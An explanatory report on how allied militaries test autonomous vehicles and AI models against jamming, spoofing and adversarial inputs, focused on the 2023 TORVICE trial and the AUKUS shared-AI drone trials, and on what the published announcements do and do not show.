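# How allied militaries test autonomous systems against jamming, spoofing and adversarial inputs

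## What these tests are and what they test against

Military autonomous vehicles are ground vehicles, aircraft, boats and submarines that carry out at least part of a task without a person steering them. Their builders have to assume that an opponent will interfere. An opponent can jam a vehicle by blocking a signal it needs, such as satellite navigation or the radio link to its operator. An opponent can also spoof it by feeding it a false signal that it treats as real, or present it with an adversarial input, which is designed to make a machine-learning model err. Militaries call a setting where someone actively does these things a contested environment. The United States, Britain and Australia have all tested autonomous vehicles in such environments, sometimes together, to learn what goes wrong before they face an enemy.

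Testers normally examine the whole system: vehicle, sensors, software, data links and the people operating it. This matters because a mission can succeed despite a failed camera, if an operator notices and takes over, or fail even though every component works.

### From sensor to action

An uncrewed supply truck, for example, takes raw measurements with cameras, rangefinders and a satellite-navigation receiver. One part of its software uses these measurements to estimate the truck's position, and another sorts what the cameras pick up into road, ditch, tree and person. A planner uses both results to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into steering and braking. A radio link brings in orders and sends out pictures. Good designs include cross-checks between the stages, but no stage can check everything. An error near the start of the chain can therefore affect the steering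 and braking even when every later stage works as designed.

Jamming first affects the sensors and the radio link. A truck that loses satellite navigation has to estimate its position from wheel rotation or landmarks instead, and without landmarks the estimate usually drifts as the truck drives on. If the truck loses its link to the operator, it has to stop, turn back or carry on alone, and somebody must have decided which before it set out. Jamming at least tends to be detectable, because software can register the loss of a signal.

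Spoofing often leaves no such trace. The false signal looks normal, so the software computes a wrong position from it, and the planner produces a route that would be sensible if that position were right. To measure the effect, testers need their own record of where the truck went, because the error may not appear in the truck's log.

Adversarial inputs act at a later stage, when a model interprets the scene. The sensor data may be accurate, as when a camera takes a true picture of a real object and the model mislabels it.

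Most of what researchers know about such attacks comes from laboratories. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, pointed out in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that laboratory researchers have complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy in the field will often have neither. A mislabelled picture also may not change the outcome of a mission, because the operator or data from another sensor may contradict the label. DARPA concluded that laboratory findings need not reflect how well the attacks would work in real operations. Testing that requires a red team, which DARPA, following the US standards institute, defines as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks in order to improve security. The blue team is the people who defend or operate the system.

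### Weather and opponents

Fog, dust, mud on a lens and a friendly unit's radio can degrade the same sensors that an opponent would target. Engineers use "robustness" to mean how well performance holds up under either ordinary conditions like these or deliberate attack, and the two overlap. A vehicle that navigates well in a deep valley, where satellite signals are poor, will probably cope with some jamming too.

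But an average failure rate over a fair sample of conditions, which is enough evidence for weather, is not enough for an opponent, because an opponent looks for the worst case and the average reveals little about it. Suppose a vehicle fails on 4 of 200 runs in conditions typical of the place where it will serve. Two per cent is then a reasonable guess at how often it will fail in those conditions next year. An opponent who works out what the four failed runs had in common can try to recreate it on every run, and the failure rate may then be nearer 100 per cent.

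The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is the instruction that governs the later stages of US weapons testing. For tests of whether systems work together, it distinguishes between natural interference, interference from friendly forces and intentional interference by an adversary. Adversaries also change their methods, so test results against them go out of date, which is mostly not a problem for results against natural conditions such as rain. For that reason, the Department calls for "more dynamic" follow-up testing where threats evolve quickly. It calls for the same with AI-enabled systems, which may change after they enter service.

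### Why the code does not show the fault

With ordinary software, engineers can look for faults by reading the program instead of catching them in the field. If a vehicle brakes for shadows because of a badly written rule, an engineer can in principle find the rule and correct it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI built from hand-written rules as "just software" and leaves it to standard software testing.

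A learned system, by contrast, gets at least part of its behaviour from training on data. Developers show a model many examples, and a training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good enough. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters. The Department of Defense notes in the guidebook that these generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model is solving. The code that runs the model is short and may contain no error, even when the model mistakes a shadow for a ditch. The cause of that mistake is spread across the parameters, none of which is labelled "shadow".

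The remaining option is to test the model on inputs, but nobody can test it on all of them. A picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can take 2 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number more than 3,000 digits long. Engineers have always faced some version of this problem, and they get round it by assuming that a system that behaves well at two nearby points will also behave well in between. That assumption is unreliable for learned models. The guidebook lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, along with opacity, unpredictable outputs and a complicated dependence on the training data. The Department of Defense adds that these factors make it harder for a test team to generalise from the tests it ran.

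Testers can still learn from examining the inside of a learned system, though this cannot yet replace running it. The guidebook recommends mathematical proof techniques as a complement to physical testing, and testers can inspect a vehicle's hand-written parts, which often include much of the control software.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, defines the three kinds of testing used in the United States. Contractors and the government both conduct developmental testing, which gives feedback on a design before production or deployment. Before full-rate production, the government alone conducts operational testing, which evaluates whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The government also conducts live-fire testing, which examines how well a system configured for combat survives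 attack and, if it is a weapon, how lethal it is.

The armed services do most of this work through their own test organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Two offices in the US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) oversee them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, and reports to the Secretary and Congress.

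The initial operational test carries the most weight of any formal event. The Department of Defense requires vehicles representative of those that will enter service, with trained operators, under realistic combat conditions that include a contested environment. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in the roles they would fill on a real deployment, because an engineer who has worked on a prototype for three years knows when to restart it, unlike a corporal who first used it last month.

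Live-fire testing is named for shooting at vehicles, but under the 2024 instruction it also covers non-kinetic attack, including cyber attack and interference in the electromagnetic spectrum. Testers must establish how susceptible the system is to an attack, which weaknesses threaten the mission, and whether and how fast the system can resume its work afterwards. For AI-enabled systems, the instruction refers operational testers to a separate manual.

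### Trials that inform and tests that decide

Many of the autonomous vehicle "tests" that governments announce fall outside these formal kinds. Some are demonstrations, which show an audience that the vehicle can do something at least once. Others are experiments, in which scientists vary the conditions to see what happens. In an acceptance test, by contrast, testers measure the vehicle against requirements set beforehand, and a decision to buy or field it depends on the result.

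The same result can mean different things in an experiment and an acceptance test. In an experiment, the red team may well increase the interference until the vehicle fails, because the scientists want to find its breaking point. The same failures would count against the vehicle in an acceptance test. A smooth run also proves less in an experiment, since the vehicle may be a prototype with its designers standing by, and nobody may have decided beforehand how much interference it had to withstand.

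The US Department of Defense says testers should make the most of data from exercises and other events, but the initial operational test must still cover every requirement the data did not satisfy. For major programmes, an assessment of a pre-production system cannot replace this test. The official responsible for a purchase must consider the test reports, but may weigh them against cost and urgency.

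The term "operational demonstration" can mislead readers of official documents. In the American rules, it means a formal test event for programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. If such a programme is to go straight into service, testers must plan the demonstration as though it were an initial operational test, which makes it close to an acceptance test. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that DOT&E, the independent test office, had only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes on its oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use the route to avoid testing that the law requires.

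The three allies' joint trials are of the experimental kind. Most fall under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technologies. According to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS status update*, Pillar II began in September 2021 with four technology areas and gained four more in April 2022. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* now lists six, including electronic warfare and "autonomy and artificial intelligence". The partners did not announce the first "signature project" until May 2026. It is due to deliver payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles from 2027. Government scientists do much of the trial work. Britain's come from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)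 and Australia's from the Defence Science and Technology Group. The United States has no single counterpart. DARPA pays outside teams to do research, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own laboratories.

### What reaches the public

Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, the British announcement of the 2023 trial in South Australia, is typical of what governments publish about such events. The stated purpose was to identify and resolve vulnerabilities in robotic vehicles and their sensors. The announcement names the host country and the participants, and lists the broad kinds of attack: electronic warfare, lasers, and attacks on positioning and timing signals such as GPS. It mentions "a large number of missions" but not how many there were, how many failed, or which attack did the most damage. In another announcement, of a trial with AI-enabled uncrewed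 aircraft, Dstl used the word "successful", which for an experiment may mean only that the equipment ran and the scientists got their data.

Militaries have good reason to withhold detailed results, because a table of failures sorted by type of attack would show an opponent which attack to use. But without those results, outsiders cannot distinguish a vehicle that withstood every attack from one whose engineers learned a great deal from its repeated failures.

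Formal American tests are more fully documented. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. Causes of the shortfalls included test articles that did not represent the fielded system, too little data, and ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions. Of the 11 systems whose operational effectiveness it could assess, DOT&E found 4 effective. It found 6 of 12 survivable. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, few of them autonomous, so they are not direct evidence about uncrewed vehicles. DOT&E also noted that cyber attack remains the most common non-kinetic threat in its tests, ahead of threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, which include jamming and spoofing.

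The office behind that record has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and by September the number had recovered to 45, according to a Military Times report on a GAO audit. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 within a year, though some of the programmes removed had finished testing or ended. Staff told the auditors about gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. GAO identified a risk that faults will go undocumented, but did not identify any confirmed case of one reaching troops.

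On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official justified the change by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the collection. That worry has some merit, since many small disclosures can add up to a large one. But the law already lets DOT&E classify its report if it gives Congress an unclassified version at the same time, and the reports it took down were all unclassified, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found the files still reachable on the Pentagon's own site on August 17 and has published links to preserved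 copies. Anyone, including adversaries, can therefore still read the old reports, and the restriction will mainly affect future ones.

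## The 2023 trial of robotic vehicles under electronic attack in South Australia

For about a month in 2023, British and American robotic vehicles tried to carry out missions at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia while Australian government scientists attacked them. The trial was called TORVICE, short for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment. The three governments announced it in February 2024, four months after it ended. Nearly all public information about the trial comes from their short announcements and a few answers that Dstl gave a journalist.

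### A project older than AUKUS

TORVICE began as an American and Australian project. *Australia Defense Science and Technology Group Visits TARDEC* (Roddin, 2016) reports that two Australian defence scientists visited TARDEC, the US Army's vehicle research centre in Michigan, in February 2016 to discuss it. By October the two countries had held a first trial at Woomera, a remote test range in South Australia, where engineers in Michigan operated a modified Jeep over a satellite link. The trial included no attacks on the vehicle. The engineers first wanted a baseline for long-distance control, according to *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (Aliotta, 2016). The Army was worried about supply runs. TARDEC's director, Paul Rogers, said fielding autonomous vehicles would be "a non-starter" if an enemy could stop deliveries of water, fuel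 and ammunition just by spoofing GPS.

*An exciting new take on back seat driving* (2016), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST), describes plans for two more trials. In 2017 the team would try to defeat the vehicles with electronic warfare, the military use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to attack or protect equipment, and then use the results to harden the vehicles. In 2019 it would test whether the hardening worked.

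This was a sensible design, because the first trial would show how the vehicles behaved when left alone and the last would show whether the repairs held. But in February 2024 none of the three governments mentioned the plan or said whether the 2017 and 2019 trials had taken place. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* noted only that American and Australian officials had worked together on TORVICE before. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the American vehicles at Cultana had been hardened and were being retested, or were new and being attacked for the first time.

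### The vehicles, their missions and the attacks

Britain sent two Vikings, six-wheeled uncrewed vehicles that can each carry 750 kilograms. The United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptor pickup trucks, running an autonomy system that the US Army had developed. The official announcements did not list the vehicles, but a Dstl spokesperson gave the list and the trial dates, September 4 to October 5, to the defence publisher Janes (Savage, 2024).

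U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) said the five vehicles represented "autonomous Multi-Domain Launchers" and other uncrewed ground vehicles on missions of long-range precision fires and associated tasks. Such a launcher is an uncrewed truck that would carry rockets or missiles to a firing position, and "long-range precision fires" means hitting distant targets with them. None of the vehicles at Cultana carried weapons. The only specific mission Dstl mentioned was route reconnaissance, in which a vehicle drives ahead and reports what it finds.

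Stand-in vehicles are reasonable for studying navigation and radio links, since a pickup and a launcher can carry the same receivers and software. They are a weaker guide to whether a real launcher would complete its mission. A loaded launcher is far heavier than a Jeep, takes longer to stop, and has to fire at the end of the drive, which no vehicle at Cultana did.

The Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers aimed at optical sensors such as cameras, and interference with positioning and timing signals. The governments did not publish how strong the attacks were or whether the scientists ever used more than one kind at once.

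That list does not include adversarial inputs. A laser that spoils a camera's picture may well cause a model to misread the scene, but no government reported showing the vehicles anything designed to fool a model that was receiving good pictures. It is also unclear how much of what the scientists attacked was a learned system. The Vikings probably had one. Defence Procurement International's *HORIBA MIRA leads £3m contract for an end-to-end autonomous resupply system* described the Viking's software as using "vision-based AI" to recognise terrain and objects, including where GPS is unavailable, but that is promotional material about the product in general, and the version at Cultana may have differed. The only evidence about the American vehicles is the spokesperson's mention of an Army autonomy system, which could mean anything from hand-written rules to a large trained model.

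### Completing the mission and keeping the network

According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and whether they could preserve network connectivity. A vehicle can do either without the other.

*NeBula* (2021), a paper on an entry in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground, describes a run in a Pennsylvania mine in August 2019. A wheeled robot drove 1.26 kilometres through the mine, including long periods out of contact, and returned to communication range at the end. The mine itself cut the signal, without any jamming. A tester who scored only connectivity would have marked the run down heavily, even though the robot kept operating without a connection.

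The opposite case, in which a vehicle's position is spoofed but its radio still works, is more worrying. The vehicle can drive to the wrong place and keep reporting the wrong location. Other vehicles or a commander may then plan around those reports. This risk is particularly relevant to TORVICE because its vehicles formed a network.

How much a lost link matters depends on the mission. A supply truck can lose contact for an hour and still deliver its load. A scout vehicle can complete its route without a link, but its pictures may be of no use to the commander if they arrive six hours late. A launcher would presumably need the link to receive its order to fire.

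The original project also relied on the link as a backup. DST explained in 2016 that if an autonomous vehicle malfunctioned or had to stop, a person could take over remotely and finish the mission. This works only if the link still functions after whatever disrupted the vehicle.

A link can carry data and still be too slow for direct remote driving, a problem that a test would miss if it checked only whether messages arrived. David Conger, who led TORVICE for the Americans, told Aliotta that a delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds makes direct remote driving significantly less effective. At Woomera the delay was about one second, and Conger concluded that remote operation would be viable only if the vehicle could do some of the driving itself.

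Designers sometimes have to choose between keeping a vehicle in contact and completing its mission. They can program it to turn back when it loses the link or to continue without it. A single combined score would hide that choice, so testers need to record the two abilities separately and state which one the mission required. None of the governments explained how the scientists at Cultana scored either ability.

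### "Successfully demonstrated" or "identify and resolve"

The Australian Department of Defence opened its announcement by saying that the three countries had "successfully demonstrated the integration of advanced autonomy and artificial intelligence" to test how resilient autonomous vehicles are. Taken literally, this means only that they put the technology together and ran the test, which would be true even if the vehicles had failed most of their missions. The department would need little more than a record of the vehicles driving under attack with their AI switched on to support it.

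None of the governments claimed outright that the vehicles proved resilient, though a hurried reader will come away with that impression. Showing resilience would require a standard set before the trial, completion rates with and without interference, and some reason to believe that the attacks resembled what a capable enemy would do. No government published any of this.

Britain and the United States described the trial differently, but Dstl and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command both said its purpose was to "identify and resolve" vulnerabilities. Evidence that the trial had identified them would be a list of faults, each tied to a kind of attack and preferably reproduced more than once. A month without failures would suggest that the attacks had been too weak.

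To "resolve" a problem, engineers have to do much more. They have to make a change, repeat the same attack and see the vehicle cope. They also need ordinary runs without interference, in case the change has made normal driving worse. Ideally the attackers then try something new, because a repair may block one version of an attack but not similar ones.

The teams may not have had time to repair and retest the vehicles at Cultana. The 2016 plan allowed about two years between the attack and the retest, but the 2023 trial lasted 32 days. Rogers had expected repairs to involve both new hardware and software that lets the vehicle notice trouble and adjust its mission. A team might make some of the software changes in a few weeks, but new hardware usually takes longer. Dstl's statements also suggest that some of the work would come later. It wrote that the outcomes "will improve" resilience, and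 its spokesperson told Savage that the trial was partly meant to find future technologies that could make the systems more reliable.

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, came closest to claiming that vulnerabilities had been fixed. She said that the partners had performed "rigorous red teaming" to "assess and mitigate vulnerabilities", but she too gave only the purpose of the red teaming, not its results. It is also slightly unclear which event she meant, because she had just mentioned the partners' April 2023 trial of shared AI models in Britain, and "this exercise" in her next sentence could refer to that or to TORVICE.

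The American announcement also refers to a "congested" electronic warfare environment, although the C in TORVICE stands for "contested". Congested airwaves are crowded, often with signals from friendly or neutral users. A vehicle might handle that well and still fail against an opponent who is trying to stop it. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command went on to describe deliberate attacks, so "congested" was probably imprecise wording.

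The three accounts corroborate each other less than they seem to, because the governments evidently worked from a common draft. The Australian department quoted Shane Canney, a senior official at the Defence Science and Technology Group, on the value of understanding how robotic vehicles react in contested environments. The Americans attributed an identical sentence to Peter Shoubridge, another senior Australian defence official. A second quotation also appears under both names. The announcements are therefore best read as one source with national edits.

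### What the governments left out

The most basic omissions are the number of runs and the success rate. Dstl's "large number of missions" could mean thirty or three hundred for five vehicles in a month. If it was closer to thirty, luck could explain much of the result.

There is also no comparison with runs free of attack, and the Woomera trial shows why one is needed. Conger said in 2016 that autonomous vehicles detected rocks and trees accurately but had great difficulty sensing potholes and ditches in time to stop. If a vehicle at Cultana drove into a ditch while the Australians were jamming it, only repeated drives over the same ground without interference could show whether the jamming was the cause.

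The governments also did not report how often operators intervened. After Woomera, an engineer did at least say that the Jeep had reached useful speeds with "minimal operator takeover". If operators at Cultana took over whenever an attack confused a vehicle, many missions may have succeeded even though the autonomy failed. That could be an acceptable result for the whole system, including its operators, but it would be a poor one for the software.

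Nobody has published what the Australian scientists who attacked the vehicles knew about them beforehand, or whether they could change their methods after seeing what worked. There is also no public list of fixes, or any statement that the teams made any.

The need for secrecy justifies withholding a breakdown of failures by type of attack, and perhaps the details of a repair. An enemy would seem to gain little from knowing the total number of runs or that a retest took place. The US Army was more open in 2016, when it published the length of the delay on its satellite link and admitted the trouble with ditches.

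### Since the trial

The three defence ministers probably made the first public reference to the trial in December 2023, two months before the announcements. Their statement, reproduced in MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security*, mentioned joint work "in South Australia in October 2023", and TORVICE ended early that October. The ministers listed the work under Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies, the AUKUS effort to share AI models, which they aimed to bring into national programmes in 2024. Australia and Britain later called TORVICE a step towards doing this on land, but neither named a vehicle programme that would use the results.

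As of December 2026, no technical paper on the trial appears to be public, nor does any follow-up under the same name. The Australian Department of Defence's *capability achievements*, a list of AUKUS Pillar II accomplishments, omits TORVICE. It includes a 2025 exercise in which the partners used their resilient-AI technologies on air, land and sea platforms, but doesn't mention electronic attacks on those platforms. In the latest land experiment on the list, held in Britain in 2026, soldiers launched up to six drones at a time to search woodland for targets. The department's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reported no adversity other than difficult terrain and near-continuous rain. The partners may have repeated the Cultana attacks under another name or in secret trials.

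## The AUKUS trials of shared AI models, 2023 to 2026

TORVICE was one branch of the AUKUS work on Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). In the other RAAIT trials, scientists from the three countries built AI models together, flew them on one another's drones and retrained them during the trials. The partners signed a formal agreement for this work in 2024. *AUKUS* (2026), a written answer to Parliament from the UK Ministry of Defence, says the agreement aims to "evaluate and improve the resilience and dependability" of autonomous systems and to make different countries' systems interoperable, meaning able to exchange data, models and commands. These two aims call for different tests. Officials have reported considerable progress on interoperability but have published almost nothing on resilience. They have released no recognition rates or other scores for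 any of the trials described here.

### Upavon, April 2023

The first trial took place around Upavon airfield on Salisbury Plain, a military training area in southern England. Drones flew as a swarm, a group that divides a task among its members, to detect and track military vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) lists two types of drone, one British and one Australian, and several ground vehicles, including a Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. The last two were presumably there as targets.

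Joint teams developed machine-learning models to recognise the vehicles and ran them on different countries' drones. The ministry claimed that the exchange of AI models between the three countries and the "live retraining of models in flight" were both world firsts. *Aukus 'looks to drive AI into military capabilities'* (Lloyd, 2023) reported that the retraining was meant to make the models better at recognising known targets and to add targets that emerged during the trial. Hugh Jeffrey, a senior Australian defence official, said the partners shared the updated models immediately.

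"Retraining in flight" could mean that a drone's own computer adjusted the model, or that engineers on the ground retrained a copy and radioed it up. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) said the retraining happened "at the edge", which means near the action rather than in a distant data centre and fits either reading. Engineers on the ground can check a new version before uploading it, if they have time, whereas a drone that adjusts its own model could start using the new version before anyone has looked at it.

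According to a White House fact sheet quoted by Breaking Defense (2023), one aim of the partners' early work was "improving the resilience" of AI systems in contested environments. But no government reported any interference with the drones at Upavon. The models had to handle new targets, which tests how fast a team can adapt a model but not how the model behaves under attack.

### Project Convergence, 2024

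The next shared-model trial was part of Project Convergence, a large US-led experiment with allied forces. Britain and Australia announced the trial on August 9, 2024. Each country flew several drones in the same airspace, while a joint team on the ground retrained the models and loaded them onto the aircraft. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* described drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets, though the strikes were simulated (Australian Department of Defence, 2024).

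Robert Hunjet, who led the Australian side, said the partners were able to "stretch the technology and test its true capability". This suggests they were looking for the point where it would fail, but he did not say whether they found it. In its announcement, Britain promised that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", but did not say what would count as proof.

The same announcement mentions protecting armoured vehicles from electronic warfare, laser and GPS attacks as an example of AUKUS work other than the drone trial. The attacks listed match those at TORVICE. No government reported interference with the drones at Project Convergence.

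### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model. Suppose testers show a model 1,000 pictures of military vehicles and it labels 950 correctly. Engineers then retrain it to recognise a new type of truck. Retraining changes parameters that the model also uses to recognise the other vehicles, so it can get worse at recognising them. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. The new version might score 960 on the same pictures, or 700, and the engineers have to run the test again because they cannot tell which by reading the parameters.

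Rerunning a fixed set of pictures may take a computer only minutes. This would show whether an updated model still identifies tanks. It would reveal much less about how well the model identifies the new truck, because the engineers probably have few pictures of it and need most of them for training. They therefore have the least test evidence for the ability the update was meant to add. A full flight test, with real weather and an operator acting on the labels, would provide more, but a team that updates its model several times a day cannot repeat one after every update.

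Exchanging models between countries makes them harder to test. A model that works well with one drone's camera may do worse with another that has a different resolution or flies higher. If engineers fly the original model and four updated versions on three types of drone, there are fifteen combinations to test. A thorough test of the original on one type of drone covers only one. Many of the others will probably behave much the same, but testers cannot assume so because small changes can affect how learned systems behave.

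If updates travel by radio, an opponent's jamming may stop some drones from receiving them, and the swarm will then fly with different versions of the model. Retraining on field data also gives the opponent some influence over the model, since the opponent partly controls what the drones see. A robustness test would therefore have to cover the updating process as well as the model.

Refusing to update a model is also risky, because a model that has never seen the enemy's new vehicle may well miss it, however well it did in tests. The partners therefore have to decide how much checking an update needs before it flies. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing of AI has rules on retesting after a model changes, but the public accounts of these experiments do not explain how the partners handled retesting. The UK Ministry of Defence mentioned only that the teams at Upavon applied "test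 and evaluation processes", without saying whether they did so before or after each update.

### Relying on an ally's data

After Project Convergence, Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official who had also commented on TORVICE, argued that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems "based solely on US operational data". This is plausible because pictures from three countries are likely to cover more kinds of terrain, weather and camera than pictures from one.

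A country that flies a shared model depends on data it did not collect. To judge whether the model will work in snow, British testers need to know whether the training pictures included snow and who labelled them. They also need to know which pictures the partners kept out of the training data. If an ally's test pictures have slipped into the shared training data, the model can score well on them because it was trained on them.

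The best-documented case of one ally relying on another's evidence involves the P-8, a crewed submarine-hunting aircraft. In December 2023, Dstl (2023) announced that British-supplied algorithms had processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. In July 2025, an Australian P-8A used jointly developed algorithms to analyse data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence credits the algorithms with finding submarines faster than human operators could alone, but does not mention false alarms.

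Britain had not yet flown the shared AI models on its own P-8s by June 2026. In a parliamentary answer, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026), a minister said that Britain planned to do so and was meanwhile benefiting from "data, insights and operational learnings" from its partners' use. This is a reasonable way to save time, especially as all three countries fly the same type of aircraft. But sound travels differently in different waters, so good results off Australia are weaker evidence of how the models would perform in the North Atlantic.

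The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026) lists plans for 2026 that include a shared "test and reference environment" in which the partners could simulate real operations. This would let each country check an ally's results for itself, if it could run the same version of a model through the same simulated missions. The Royal Navy did not say whether the simulations would include jamming or spoofing.

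### Talisman Sabre 2025 and Salisbury Plain 2026

In July 2025 the partners took RAAIT to Talisman Sabre, a large military exercise in Australia. They used autonomous aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay. A military headquarters directed the missions, which were reconnaissance and simulated strikes. The UK Ministry of Defence later told Parliament that this was the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems" at the exercise.

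This was a more realistic setting than Upavon, with an enemy in the scenario and a headquarters giving orders. But an enemy landing does not necessarily involve interference with the drones' sensors or radio links, and the governments reported none. They also did not say whether anyone retrained a model during the exercise.

The partners retrained models again in March 2026, when they returned to Salisbury Plain for the British Army's annual warfighting experiment. Soldiers repeatedly checked the drones' identifications, and the models got better at spotting targets in woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, called retraining models in the field and swapping them through common standards "a real force multiplier". The partners also tried early versions of an "AI Toolbox" for training, retraining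 and sharing models. The question of retesting is more pressing now that retraining, a world first in 2023, is becoming routine.

The experiment finished with "assessed missions" to test the operators' effectiveness and the technology's limits. The term suggests that the missions were judged against written criteria, though neither the criteria nor the scores are public. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three countries took turns flying missions in the last of the three weeks to test how well their systems shared data. Information from a British swarm went to a British server, which passed it to American and Australian servers.

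The British Army said that enemies in Ukraine have become skilled at jamming the signals between drones and their pilots, and argued that AI-powered swarms can help get around this. A drone that recognises targets by itself does need its pilot less, but a swarm that shares what it finds through a server still needs a link to that server, which an enemy can also jam. Nobody reported jamming any signals during the trial on Salisbury Plain.

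### Sharing control at sea

The partners' naval experiments, the Maritime Big Play series, have mostly involved controlling one another's vehicles. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators there controlled systems off the American coast. At Talisman Sabre in July 2025, Australia handed control of a large British underwater vehicle, then in Britain, back to the British. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) also described how the partners and Japan used underwater sound signals to assign tasks to an uncrewed vehicle. None of these accounts mentions interference.

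An exercise in late 2025 came closer. More than 200 people tested about 30 new technologies off Australia's east coast. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) lists two electronic warfare products among them, one designed for deception. The department did not say whether anyone used either product to interfere with the partners' own autonomous vehicles, which would have made the exercise a robustness trial as well.

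In October 2026 the partners held another demonstration off Southern California, with both crewed and autonomous systems, according to *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026). At the organisers' request, a British and an American company integrated an uncrewed boat with underwater vehicles it could launch, then tested and demonstrated the combination, all within 48 hours. They then carried out repeated simulated attacks on surface targets, according to MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026).

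Another British company, DAS, showed software that lets underwater vehicles divide up tasks with less central direction. *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (Newsroom America, 2026), a republished British government release, quotes a DAS consultant as saying that this made them more reliable where communications are "degraded or denied". The obvious test of that claim is to cut the link mid-mission and count the tasks the vehicles still complete. None of the three accounts of the event reports that anyone did this or interfered with the vehicles in any other way.

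Australia, Japan and the United States connected their systems through one underwater network at Keen Sword 27, an exercise held in Japan in late 2026 outside AUKUS. A Japanese underwater vehicle sent its position to an Australian communication node, which passed it to an American gateway and on to an American ground station. A command then travelled back to the vehicle. Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) reported no interference. The chain fails if any link fails, so an opponent would have to break only one. If each of the three links were available 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be available about 86 per cent of the time.

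### Interoperability and robustness

As far as the public record shows, all these events were mainly trials of interoperability, which succeed when a message arrives or when one country's model runs on another's drone. A robustness trial also needs something that might prevent this. The near-continuous rain on Salisbury Plain added a little unplanned difficulty, but within RAAIT only TORVICE is publicly known to have included deliberate attacks.

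Successfully sharing an AI model can make the allies more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. If all three countries fly the same model, an input that fools one country's drones may fool everyone's, whereas three separately trained models might not all make the same mistake. Sharing observations can help, because an ally's sensor may contradict a false reading. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the partners share mostly models or mostly observations, and only a trial with interference could measure it.

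The partners may have run such trials without announcing them. In *Electronic Warfare* (2026), a UK Ministry of Defence answer about a different AI project, a minister said the ministry does not routinely give details of how its AI projects perform. The lack of published results is therefore only weak evidence that no such trials took place, but the lack of any mention of attacks is slightly stronger evidence, because the three governments publicised the attacks at TORVICE.

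### What should count as success

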